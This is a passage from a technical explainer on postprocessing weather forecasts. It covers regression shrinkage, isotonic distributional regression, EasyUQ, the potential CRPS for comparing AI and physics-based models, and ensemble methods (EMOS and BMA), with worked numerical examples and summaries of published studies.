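Least squares chooses the a and b that minimise the average of (y − a − bx)² over the training pairs. Let μₓ and σₓ be the mean and standard deviation of the past forecasts, μᵧ and σᵧ those of the observations, and r the correlation between the two. For any given b, the best intercept is the one that makes the errors average zero, a = μᵧ − bμₓ. The mean squared error is then

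σᵧ² − 2brσₓσᵧ + b²σₓ².

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = r σᵧ/σₓ,

and the error variance that remains is σᵧ²(1 − r²).

At an invented station, the forecasts have a mean of 12 °C and a standard deviation of 6 °C, the observations have a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Then b = 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, a = 10 − 0.75 × 12 = 1.0, and the error standard deviation is 5√(1 − 0.81) = 2.18 °C. With b = 1, the mean squared error is 25 − 54 + 36 = 7, so the error standard deviation is 2.65 °C. The intervals and probabilities in the table assume normal errors.

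| | Bias subtraction | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected value for a forecast of 4 °C | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrected value for a forecast of 12 °C | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Corrected value for a forecast of 20 °C | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Error standard deviation | 2.65 | 2.18 |
| 90% interval for a forecast of 20 °C | 13.6 to 22.4 | 12.4 to 19.6 |
| Chance of more than 20 °C, for a forecast of 20 °C | 22% | 3% |

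The mean bias is 2 degrees. Subtracting it from a forecast of 20 °C still leaves the forecast 2 degrees too warm on average. A forecast of 4 °C needs no correction, so subtracting the mean bias makes it 2 degrees too cold on average.

The slope is 0.75 because an unusually high forecast probably reflects both warm weather and a positive model error that day, and only the warm weather carries over to the observation. If the forecasts vary about as much as the weather does, σᵧ/σₓ is close to one and b is close to r, which is below one for any imperfect forecast. The correlation falls with lead time. Ten days ahead, a physics-based run still produces warm and cold spells of realistic strength, but often on the wrong dates, so b approaches zero and the corrected forecast approaches the long-run mean. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean shrinkage.

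The slope can also exceed one when the forecasts vary too little. *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model* (Bremnes, Nipen and Seierstad, 2023) compared forecasts with readings at 183 Norwegian stations. For wind speed, the forecasts from ECMWF's models and from the AI model Pangu-Weather had only about 70% of the observed standard deviation. At that ratio b = r/0.7, so the slope exceeds one when the correlation is above 0.7. The regression then strengthens high winds instead of damping them. For temperature, ECMWF's forecasts varied slightly more than the observations, which lowers b.

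AI models trained to minimise squared error are a special case, because the forecast with the smallest squared error is the mean of y given the model's inputs. For such a forecast, the covariance of x and y equals the variance of x, so b = 1 and a = 0, and the regression doesn't shrink the forecast any further. This holds only for the gridded data used in training, so a station in a valley can still need a different slope.

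A regression fitted to a full year of temperatures can hide the need for shrinkage. Suppose forecasts and observations share a seasonal cycle with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and their daily departures from it each have a standard deviation of 4 °C but a correlation of only 0.3. The overall correlation and the regression slope are then both (64 + 0.3 × 16)/80 = 0.86, although the right slope for the daily departures is 0.3. Fitting the regression to departures from the seasonal normal gives the right slope.

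Because the coefficients are estimated from n independent training pairs, the error variance for a new forecast x grows by a factor of about 1 + 1/n + (x − μₓ)²/(nσₓ²). This widens the interval for the 20 °C forecast above by about 7% with 20 pairs and by less than 1% with 200.

### From a corrected value to a distribution

The corrected values vary less than the observations. In the example, their standard deviation is rσᵧ = 4.5 °C, against 5 °C for the observations, so a forecaster who issues only a + bx will forecast extremes too rarely. The error term, with standard deviation σ = 2.18 °C, accounts for the remaining variance, since 4.5² + 2.18² = 5². Issuing the whole distribution N(a + bx, σ²) includes that variance in the forecast.

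Adding the right uncertainty to the corrected value also improves the score. If the errors are normal, the mean absolute error of the corrected value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, while the mean CRPS of the distribution is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The score therefore falls by 29%, from 1.74 to 1.23 °C in the example, with the central value unchanged.

A constant σ is often too crude, because temperature errors can be larger in one season than another and wind errors tend to grow with wind speed. A forecaster can estimate σ separately for each month or make it depend on the forecast, for instance with log σ = c + dx, where the logarithm keeps σ positive. The forecaster then estimates a, b, c and d together by minimising the mean CRPS or the mean logarithmic score.

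Quantile regression drops the normal shape as well. For each probability level τ it fits a separate line, qτ = aτ + bτx, by minimising the average of a lopsided penalty:

- τ(y − qτ) if the observation is above the line,
- (1 − τ)(qτ − y) if it is below.

For τ = 0.9, the loss for an observation above the line is nine times the loss for one equally far below it, so the best line has about 90% of the observations under it. Lines for many levels together describe a distribution that can be skewed and widen as x grows. This requires more coefficients, and lines for neighbouring levels can cross, which would put the 80% quantile above the 90% quantile.

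*Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (Landry, Charantonis and Monteleoni, 2024) tests these options on Canada's global deterministic model. It uses 1,066 stations in North America and lead times of one to ten days, with training data from 2019 and 2020 and test data from 2021. The baseline is a normal distribution with the bias and the error standard deviation estimated separately for each station, start time, lead time and month. The regressions also use other model variables, which a later section covers.

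| Method | Mean CRPS (K) |
|---|---|
| Raw run | 2.93 |
| Linear regression, single value | 2.47 |
| Baseline: monthly bias and spread, normal | 1.92 |
| Linear quantile regression, 32 levels | 1.90 |
| Linear regression, normal distribution | 1.70 |
| Neural network, normal distribution | 1.63 |
| Neural network, 32 quantiles | 1.64 |

The baseline has no slope and no extra predictors, yet it easily beats the linear regression that issues a single value, because it includes an uncertainty estimate. Having linear regression predict a normal distribution instead of a single value lowers the score by 31%, close to the theoretical 29%. Linear quantile regression hardly improves on the baseline. Landry and colleagues suggest that a linear model is too limited to predict so many interrelated numbers. The choice between quantiles and a normal distribution can't explain the result, since the neural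 network does equally well with either. None of the methods was perfectly calibrated, as too many observations fell in the first and last bins of every rank histogram.

### What a single run cannot supply

The width of all these distributions depends on the forecast value, the place and the time of year. Two January days with the same x get the same distribution, even if one has a settled high and the other has an approaching storm whose track is uncertain. The regression gives the average uncertainty over all past days with a similar forecast, and cannot adjust it to today's weather.

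An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that half of the days with a forecast of 20 °C are settled, with an error standard deviation of 1.0 °C, and the other half are unsettled, with an error standard deviation of 2.9 °C. The average variance is still 4.75, so the regression issues a standard deviation of 2.18 °C for all of them. Its 90% interval then contains nearly all of the observations on settled days, 78% on unsettled days, and 89% overall. The overall coverage is close to the nominal 90%, and an analyst who has only x cannot tell the two kinds of day apart.

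The mean CRPS in this case is 1.18 °C. A forecaster who knew each morning which kind of day it was would score 1.10 °C, only 6% better, even though the true uncertainty varies by a factor of three. A method that ignores daily changes in uncertainty can therefore have an average score close to that of a method that captures them. The difference matters much more to someone who has to act on a particular day.

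Past errors have the advantage of containing every source of error, including faults in the model and the mismatch between a grid box and a station. Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* that an ensemble that varies only the starting state covers only one of these sources.

### Isotonic distributional regression

The normal regression assumes a straight line and a bell shape, and quantile regression still assumes straight lines. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, assume neither. Their method requires only that a higher forecast makes higher observations more likely. Formally, if x ≤ x′, then

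Fₓ(z) ≥ Fₓ′(z) for every z,

so the probability of staying at or below any threshold z never rises as the forecast rises. Equivalently, every quantile stays level or goes up with x. Subject to this condition, the method finds the distributions that fit the training data best. The steps are:

1. Sort the training pairs by forecast value.
2. Choose a threshold z, and replace each observation by 1 if it is at or below z and by 0 if it is above.
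3. Read the resulting sequence from the lowest forecast to the highest. It should never increase. Wherever it does, replace the neighbouring values that are out of order by their average, and repeat until no increase remains. This is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.
4. Do the same with every observed value as the threshold.
5. For each forecast value, read off the results across the thresholds. They form the distribution function Fₓ.

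This example of the procedure uses five invented forecasts of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 °C, with respective observations of 9, 14, 11, 12 and 17 °C.

| Threshold z | Zeros and ones, in order of x | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0, 0 |
| 12 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 0 |
| 14 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 17 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

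At z = 12, the second and third values are out of order and average ½. The fourth value, 1, is higher than that average, so all three go into one pool with an average of ⅔. The second value at each z gives the distribution for a forecast of 12 °C, with probabilities of ½ for 11 °C, ⅙ for 12 °C and ⅓ for 14 °C. A forecast of 14 °C gets the same distribution. For a forecast of 16 °C, the probabilities are ⅔ for 12 °C and ⅓ for 14 °C.

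A new forecast usually falls between two training values, so the method interpolates between their distribution functions. For a forecast of 15 °C, halfway between the training values of 14 and 16 °C, the probabilities are 25% for 11 °C, 42% for 12 °C and 33% for 14 °C. For a forecast outside the training range, the method uses the distribution at the nearest end of that range.

The result of the pooling has a closed form. With the n forecasts in increasing order, the fitted value at position j is

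F̂ⱼ(z) = min over k ≤ j of max over l ≥ j of (the average of 1{yᵢ ≤ z} for i = k, …, l).

Henzi and colleagues proved that this solution is the only one that minimises the mean CRPS on the training data under the ordering condition. The CRPS adds up squared differences over all thresholds, and the pooling minimises the squared difference at each threshold separately, so there is no trade-off between thresholds. For the same reason, the solution remains the best if some thresholds are weighted more heavily. By contrast, the coefficients of a fitted normal distribution depend on the score used to fit it.

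The ordering condition is mild but does not always hold. It fails, for example, when the true distributions are normal with different widths, because their distribution functions then cross. Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* that this matters little in practice, because the crossing lies far out in a tail when the widths differ only modestly.

The toy case also shows the method's weaknesses. For a forecast of 18 °C, the method gives a probability of one to 17 °C, because that forecast is not pooled with any other. The method needs hundreds of pairs because it assumes no line or shape. Even then, it gives probability only to values that occur in the training data.

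A related flaw went unnoticed for several years. *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Biegert, Resin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three-day wind forecasts from an AI model and computed PIT values on a separate year. With the usual 17 bins the histogram looked roughly flat, but with 100 bins it had spikes at ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼ and ¾. The spikes arise because PIT values are nearly always fractions whose denominator is the size of a pool, and many pool sizes can produce a simple fraction such as ½. In the toy case, when the forecast is 12 °C, any reading between 11 and 12 °C has a PIT value of exactly ½, and any reading between 12 and 14 °C has exactly ⅔. Replacing each step with a small smooth curve removed the spikes and hardly changed the CRPS (0.4395 against 0.4397 metres per second), but it introduced other departures from a flat histogram. How best to smooth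 the method is still an open problem.

### EasyUQ

EasyUQ is isotonic distributional regression with a single forecast value as its only predictor. Walz and colleagues developed it for any model that outputs a single number. It has no settings to tune, but a smoothed version for continuous quantities requires a choice of smoothing width.

The tests used forecasts from ECMWF's high-resolution run. One covered temperature about 1.5 kilometres above the ground at grid points worldwide, with seven years of training data and two years of test data. The other covered daily rainfall at Frankfurt airport, with eight years for training and two for testing. The main comparison was with a form of conformal prediction that fits a straight line and then places the past errors around it. Its distributions have the same shape and width every day, much like those of the MOS regression with constant variance.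 For rainfall, the table shows the version that reassigns any probability of negative amounts to zero rainfall.

| Mean CRPS | Temperature, day 3 (K) | Temperature, day 5 (K) | Rain, day 1 (mm) | Rain, day 5 (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution run, raw | 0.998 | 1.543 | 1.125 | 1.686 |
| Straight line, fixed spread | 0.731 | 1.123 | 0.850 | 1.100 |
| EasyUQ | 0.736 | 1.122 | 0.732 | 1.001 |
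| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 0.696 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.981 |

For temperature, EasyUQ's extra flexibility brings no improvement over the MOS regression. Both methods cut the raw run's score by about 27%, roughly what normal theory predicts for adding uncertainty alone. For rainfall, many days are dry and the uncertainty grows with the forecast amount. EasyUQ adapts to both features without either being specified in advance, and its score on day one is 14% lower than the regression's. A forecaster with a long archive therefore has good reason to use EasyUQ for rain. The MOS regression remains useful for temperature because it is simpler, needs fewer data and can extrapolate.

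The method works the same way on AI forecasts. Bülte and colleagues applied EasyUQ and a neural network to single runs of Pangu-Weather over Europe and compared the results with ensembles made by perturbing the model's starting state. Pangu-Weather combined with such methods gave better forecasts than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for lead times of up to five days.

### The potential CRPS

AI and physics-based models are hard to compare fairly. Many AI models are trained to minimise squared error, so ranking by squared error favours them, and weather services normally postprocess a physics-based run before anyone uses it. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) proposes postprocessing every model in the same way before scoring it. The method applies EasyUQ to the evaluation data itself, and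 the mean CRPS of the fitted distributions is called the potential CRPS.

The potential CRPS is zero only if the observations never decrease as the forecasts increase and equal forecasts are always followed by equal observations. It can't exceed the climatological distribution's score, which is half the mean absolute difference between two observations. For the five pairs above, the raw forecasts have a mean absolute error of 2.2 °C, the climatological distribution has a score of 1.52 °C and the potential CRPS is 0.37 °C.

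EasyUQ uses only the order of the forecasts, so adding a constant to every forecast, doubling them all or applying any other strictly increasing function leaves the potential CRPS unchanged. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with four sets of simulated forecasts that contained the same information on different scales. Their root-mean-square errors ranged from 7.6 to 12.5, but all four had a potential CRPS of 3.52. The potential CRPS therefore measures the information in x that a regression could use and is unaffected by errors that a regression can remove.

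One study compared ECMWF's high-resolution run with two AI models, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, using twice-daily forecasts for 2020 on a global grid of 29,040 points. When the same ECMWF analysis was used to start the forecasts and to verify them, GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for sea-level pressure, 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind at every lead time from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally scored better than the high-resolution run for pressure and wind but worse for temperature. For temperature, the potential CRPS rose from about 0.20 K at one day to just under 1 K at ten days.

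GraphCast had an advantage in this test because its developers had fine-tuned this version on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. A second comparison used AI runs that started from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The ranking for pressure and wind was generally the same whether ERA5 or the ECMWF analysis was used as the truth, but the ranking for temperature depended on that choice. At very many grid points, the temperature difference from the high-resolution run was not statistically significant. Starting from ERA5 also gives the AI runs an advantage, because ERA5 uses observations from some hours after the forecast starts. The lead over the physics-based run is therefore convincing for pressure and wind but uncertain for temperature.

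### Can a single run replace an ensemble?

Gneiting and colleagues also compared the potential CRPS of the high-resolution run with the actual mean CRPS of the ECMWF ensemble at each grid point. For all three variables, the two scores had similar values and correlations near one. The potential CRPS was somewhat lower than the ensemble's score at a lead time of one day and higher at seven and ten days.

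The match between the single run's potential CRPS and the ensemble's score results from two opposite effects, so it doesn't show that one run and a regression are as good as 51 runs. Fitting EasyUQ to the same observations used to score it lowers the potential CRPS, but this is impossible in real forecasting. The ensemble contains information about the day's weather that a single run lacks, which lowers the ensemble's score, increasingly so at longer lead times. In the temperature test by Walz and colleagues, where EasyUQ predicted years it had not been fitted to, its score was 6% higher than the ensemble's on day three and 12% higher on day five.

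Temperature is harder to predict in some places than in others, and any competent method will have higher (worse) scores in the harder places. The high correlations between local averages therefore also don't show that two methods agree about which days are uncertain.

The ensemble in these comparisons was also raw. A forecaster would postprocess either a single run or an ensemble, so the relevant test applies the same method to both. Bremnes and colleagues did this with ECMWF's ensemble and a Scandinavian regional ensemble at lead times of up to 60 hours. They fitted one regression to each ensemble's control run and another to the mean and standard deviation of its members. The ensemble version was better for temperature and wind in both systems. Landry and colleagues started with one member of an ECMWF reforecast ensemble and added the others step by step. Adding just the second member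 sharply improved the forecasts at lead times of one and two days.

A test on African rainfall suggests that part of the gain from using an ensemble comes from a better central value. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, applied isotonic distributional regression to single GraphCast runs and to the mean of an AI ensemble called FGN, and scored both on years left out of the fit. The two were comparable overall, but FGN was significantly better at longer lead times. The regression used only FGN's mean, not its spread, so averaging the members may explain this advantage, although FGN is also a newer and larger model.

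A single run is still useful. An ensemble typically takes 10 to 15 times as much computing, and at short lead times a regression on a good single run captures most of the forecast skill that the CRPS can measure. The case for an ensemble is stronger at lead times beyond about three days, on days of unusual uncertainty, and for questions that involve several places or hours at once, which can't be answered with a separate regression for each station.

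### Extremes

A score averaged over all days is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts storms and heatwaves. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) therefore used the weighted CRPS in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, with a weight of 1 for values beyond a threshold and 0 elsewhere. EasyUQ is also optimal for this score, and the same fit can be used for every fixed threshold.

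One study compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) and ECMWF's high-resolution run on forecasts for 2020, with thresholds from the ERA5 record of 1979 to 2019. The ranking of the models barely changed as the threshold rose. For values beyond the monthly records, GraphCast beat the high-resolution run for every variable and lead time. At the 99th percentile, FuXi scored best in 28% of the combinations of grid point, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and the high-resolution run in 19%. But in about 97% of the combinations, no model was better than all the others by a statistically significant margin.

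Zhang and colleagues had concluded earlier in 2026 that physics-based models forecast record-breaking events better than AI models. They scored only the occasions when a record was broken, which favors models that often forecast records. The two studies also measured different things. An AI model that forecasts 36 °C before a record of 39 °C has a large error. But if it forecasts 36 °C only before exceptional heat, a regression can turn that value into a useful warning. In follow-up work on records in 2022, with all models starting from the same analysis, Biegert and colleagues found that the physics-based run was best at short lead times even by their own measure, though it was no longer consistently ahead. They traced the disagreement between the measures mainly to calibration errors, which postprocessing can correct.

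Forecasters may not achieve this potential in practice. When EasyUQ was fitted to data from 2018 and 2019 and applied to 2020, its one-day score for pressure extremes was about six times the potential score. The method fails completely for new records because it gives values absent from the training data a probability of zero, and all models then receive the same score. Estimating the probability of an unprecedented value requires a distribution whose tail extends beyond the training data, and the assumed shape of that tail largely determines the estimate.

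## Giving each ensemble member its own coefficient

When each ensemble member has its own source, which stays the same every day, a regression can estimate how accurate each source is and how much it adds to the others. The sources can be several weather services, or a physics-based model and two AI models. The single-forecast equation, y = a + bx + ε, becomes a multiple regression with one coefficient per member.

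### The full EMOS model

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting and colleagues introduced in 2005, gives y the predictive distribution

N(a + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ, c + dS²).

Forecasters had already used multiple regression to merge several models into one better value. EMOS turned the regression into a full distribution whose width can change from day to day. Its coefficients have the following meanings:

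- a is a constant that, together with the slopes, removes bias.
- bₖ is the change in the centre of the distribution when member k rises by one unit and the other members stay where they are. The bₖ don't have to sum to one. A sum below one often means that the regression shrinks the forecast towards the long-run mean, as a slope below one does for a single run.
- c is the error variance that remains even when all the members agree.
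- d is the increase in variance for each unit of S². If the spread carries no information about the error, the estimate of d is close to zero and the width stays constant.

Both c and d must be zero or positive. With c = 3 and d = 0.5, for example, a day with S² = 0.5 gets a variance of 3.25 and a day with S² = 4 gets a variance of 5. The model widens the distribution much more on the first day than on the second, which a single inflation factor could not do.

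A numerical optimiser fits the model by adjusting the m + 3 coefficients to minimise the average CRPS over the training cases. The CRPS has a closed form for a normal distribution, so it can be calculated directly from the mean and standard deviation that the trial coefficients give for each case. The optimiser can get stuck in a local minimum, so it helps to start from values that worked in the past.

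### The University of Washington study

Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on the University of Washington's ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. Its five members were all runs of the regional model MM5, with starting and boundary conditions from different sources. Three (AVN, ETA and NGM) used analyses from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), one (GEM) used the Canadian analysis, and one (NOGAPS) used the US Navy's.

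The forecasts were for sea-level pressure and surface temperature 48 hours ahead, and were tested on 39 days between 24 April and 30 June 2000. For each test day, the researchers fitted one set of coefficients for the whole region, using the 40 most recent days with data. The table compares the raw ensemble, the ensemble after a separate linear regression for each member, and EMOS. The interval is the central 66.7%, which is the nominal coverage of the five-member range.

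| | Coverage | Mean width | Mean CRPS | RMSE of central value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pressure (mb)** | | | | |
| Raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 | 1.61 | 2.73 |
| Members corrected separately | 40.7% | 2.77 | 1.66 | 2.69 |
| EMOS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| **Temperature (K)** | | | | |
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 | 2.07 | 3.18 |
| Members corrected separately | 31.1% | 2.44 | 1.89 | 2.95 |
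| EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.61 | 2.91 |

EMOS brought coverage close to nominal for both variables and lowered the CRPS by 14% for pressure and 22% for temperature. Correcting the members separately worsened coverage for pressure, because each regression pulled its member towards the same long-run mean, which reduced the spread.

For temperature, EMOS hardly improved on the central value of the separately corrected members (2.91 against 2.95), so nearly all of the further gain in CRPS came from wider distributions. For pressure, part of the gain came from the central value, which improved by 8%.

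EMOS doesn't always widen the forecast. In 28% of the pressure forecasts, its 66.7% interval was narrower than the range of the raw members. On 25 May 2000, the members' forecasts for Hope Airport in British Columbia ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 mb, while the EMOS interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 mb. The PIT value was 0.28, so the observed pressure was about 1008.2 mb.

The sample is small, covering only 39 days in one spring. It includes thousands of observations, but those from the same day are far from independent. The improvement in calibration is too large to be due to sampling error, but differences of 1% or 2% between methods could be.

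The researchers tried training windows of 19 to 62 days for pressure. Errors fell sharply up to 30 days, stayed about level until 45 and then rose slowly, presumably because older data came from a different season. Windows under 30 days also gave distributions that were too narrow. The researchers chose 40 days using the same 39 test days as the results in the table, which slightly favours EMOS.

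They also compared minimum CRPS fitting with maximum likelihood, which minimises the mean logarithmic score on the training data. For temperature, maximum likelihood gave intervals with a mean width of 5.92 K and a coverage of 72.7%, against 5.43 K and 68.6% for minimum CRPS. Maximum likelihood widens every distribution to accommodate a few large errors. However, the CRPS on the test days was almost the same (1.615 against 1.606), and for pressure the two methods differed even less. Later studies have revisited both the loss and the window length.

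### Collinear members and negative weights

These are the pressure coefficients for the day of the Hope Airport forecast. The last two columns are for EMOS+, a variant that removes negative weights step by step.

| Member | Source of analysis | EMOS | After first removal | EMOS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVN | NCEP | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| ETA | NCEP | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| NGM | NCEP | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0 |
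| GEM | Canada | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| NOGAPS | US Navy | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Taken literally, the weight of −0.16 means that the pressure forecast should go down when the ETA member goes up. The weight is negative because of collinearity, where some predictors are nearly copies of each other. Over the 40 training days, the correlations among the three NCEP members ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, while no NCEP member had a correlation above 0.92 with either of the two members from outside NCEP.

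Two unbiased forecasts are enough to show the effect. Let their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, with σ₁ the smaller, and a correlation of ρ. If the second forecast gets weight w and the first gets 1 − w, the combined error variance is

(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂,

which is smallest when

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces these optimal weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. The numerator is negative when ρ is greater than σ₁/σ₂. For error standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.2, this happens above a correlation of 0.91:

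| Error correlation ρ | Best weight for the second forecast | Combined error standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.38 | 1.98 |
| 0.97 | −0.88 | 1.94 |

A negative weight can make sense. At a correlation of 0.95, the second forecast tends to make the same error as the first, but slightly larger. If it is the higher of the two, both are probably too high, and the best estimate lies below both. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), which treats the same problem for measurements in physics, stresses that an input with a negative weight still contributes to the result.

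The weight depends heavily on a correlation that the forecaster has to estimate. In the table, raising ρ from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the weight from 0.04 to −0.38 but hardly changes the best achievable error. Using −0.38 when the true correlation is 0.90 gives an error of 2.04 instead of 2.00. The individual weights are therefore almost meaningless, although they produce a forecast nearly as good as the best one. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine*, found more generally that negative weights appear when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that the estimated weights are then very uncertain.

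### Removing negative weights with EMOS+

EMOS+ works as follows:

1. Fit the full EMOS model.
2. If every bₖ is zero or positive, stop.
3. Otherwise, set the negative coefficients to zero, recompute S² from the members that remain, and fit the model again.
4. Repeat until no coefficient is negative.

At Hope Airport, the first fit eliminated ETA. NGM's weight then fell from 0.01 to −0.09, so the second fit eliminated NGM too. AVN, the most accurate of the three NCEP members, was the only one of them left. Because the procedure never restores a member it has dropped, it doesn't always find the best set of non-negative weights.

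EMOS+ had the same CRPS as EMOS for both variables, to two decimal places. Radchenko and colleagues agree that setting negative weights to zero has merits, but point out that it isn't optimal in theory. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) helps to explain why this loses so little accuracy in practice. For unbiased forecasts whose weights sum to one, forbidding negative weights has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances before calculating the weights. If two members look more similar in the data than they really are, the constraint partly corrects the error.

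Removing near-duplicate members also changed the estimated role of the spread. For pressure, the EMOS estimates of the spread coefficient d were mostly negligible, while the EMOS+ estimates were mostly above zero. Gneiting and colleagues suggest that the collinear members had obscured the relation between spread and error. On most days, the EMOS pressure forecasts therefore had practically constant width. Their good scores are evidence for the weights and the average width, but provide little evidence about the value of daily changes in spread.

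Users of EMOS software should check how it handles the signs of coefficients. The R package ensembleMOS offers all three choices, according to its documentation, *Control parameters for Gaussian (normal) EMOS models*. The default writes each coefficient as a square, so none can be negative. The option "positive" applies the step-by-step removal, and "none" leaves the signs free.

### Why a less accurate member can be more useful

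A member's weight depends on both its own accuracy and what it adds to the other members. Suppose that models A, B and C are unbiased, with error standard deviations of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.95, and those of C are independent of both. The best combination of A and B has an error standard deviation of 2.00, no better than A alone. The best combination of A and C reduces it to 1.56, even though C is the least accurate of the three models.

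The weights can therefore help a forecasting centre decide which runs to keep. Gneiting and colleagues refitted EMOS without ETA and NGM for pressure and without NGM for temperature, and the CRPS improved by less than half a percent. The university dropped the NGM run on 1 August 2000, shortly after the test period. ETA was useless for pressure but had a substantial positive weight for temperature, so a centre should look at all the variables it forecasts before it drops a member.

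### Bayesian model averaging

EMOS merges the members into one bell curve. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, proposed keeping a separate curve for each member and averaging the curves. In Bayesian model averaging (BMA), the predictive density is

p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + … + wₘgₘ(y),

where gₖ, called a kernel, is the density of N(aₖ + bₖxₖ, σ²). The weights are zero or positive and sum to one. One can read wₖ as the probability that member k will turn out to be the best of the ensemble.

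The fit begins with an ordinary regression of y on each member separately, which gives aₖ and bₖ. The weights and σ then come from the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

- For each training case, use the current weights and σ to calculate the probability that each member was the best. For member k this is zₖ = wₖgₖ(y)/[w₁g₁(y) + … + wₘgₘ(y)].
- Set each new wₖ to the average of zₖ over all cases. Set the new σ² to the average squared error of the corrected members, with the zₖ as weights.

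When the values settle, a final search adjusts σ to minimise the CRPS on the training data.

Write fₖ = aₖ + bₖxₖ for the corrected forecasts and f̄ for their weighted mean. The variance of the BMA distribution is then

Σ wₖ(fₖ − f̄)² + σ².

The first term is the disagreement between members, and the second is the error expected even from the best member. A raw ensemble's spread includes only the first, which is why it can rise and fall with the actual error and still be too small on average.

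Raftery and colleagues used the same five-member ensemble. Their main example is a temperature forecast for Packwood, Washington, on 14 June 2000. The training errors in the table are for the corrected forecasts.

| Member | Corrected forecast (K) | RMSE in training (K) | BMA weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVN | 285.2 | 3.11 | 0.38 |
| ETA | 291.2 | 3.17 | 0.27 |
| NGM | 292.4 | 3.22 | 0.03 |
| GEM | 290.8 | 3.36 | 0.24 |
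| NOGAPS | 285.5 | 3.49 | 0.08 |

The members fell into two groups, one near 12 °C with a total weight of 0.46 and the other near 18 °C with 0.54. The BMA density therefore had two peaks. Its mean was about 15 °C, which no member had forecast, and a single normal distribution with that mean would have peaked there. The observed temperature was 292.6 K (about 19 °C), above every raw member but inside the 90% BMA interval.

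The weights again reflect collinearity. NGM had the third-smallest error but the smallest weight, because its correlation with ETA was 0.98. GEM was less accurate but less similar to the other members, and it received eight times NGM's weight.

### EMOS and BMA compared

The raw members have the same errors in both papers, so the test cases appear identical, although BMA used a 25-day window and EMOS a 40-day one.

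| | EMOS | BMA |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure: coverage of 66.7% interval | 65.9% | 65.4% |
| Pressure: mean width (mb) | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Pressure: RMSE of central value (mb) | 2.48 | 2.59 |
| Temperature: coverage of 66.7% interval | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| Temperature: mean width (K) | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Temperature: RMSE of central value (K) | 2.91 | 2.94 |
| Temperature: mean CRPS (K) | 1.61 | 1.62 |

EMOS and BMA are nearly equal for temperature, and EMOS has the better central value for pressure. One likely reason is that BMA shrinks each member as if it were the only forecast available. Averaging the members already cancels some of their errors, so the average needs less shrinkage than each member does alone. Negative weights don't explain the difference, since EMOS+ does just as well without them.

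Gneiting, in *Statistical postprocessing for ensembles of numerical weather prediction models*, calls EMOS more parsimonious and BMA more flexible. With five members, EMOS has 8 free coefficients and BMA has 15. But BMA is less flexible in one respect, as Jewson pointed out in *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature* when critiquing an early draft of the method. The single parameter σ has to set the average width, determine how strongly the width responds to the spread, and smooth the density. And since σ² can only add to the disagreement between members, BMA can't narrow an ensemble that is too wide, whereas EMOS can if d is below one.

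This objection only partly applies to the published version of BMA, because the separate regressions pull the members together before the kernels are added. Raftery and colleagues tested it on simulated ensembles, and the remaining excess spread was small. When the members had four times the correct variance, their range contained 91.3% of the observations instead of the correct 66.7%, and BMA reduced the coverage to 72.0%. When the ensemble was already calibrated, BMA made it slightly too wide, with a coverage of 71.7%. For an ensemble with too little spread, which is the usual case, the coverage with BMA was 68.4%.

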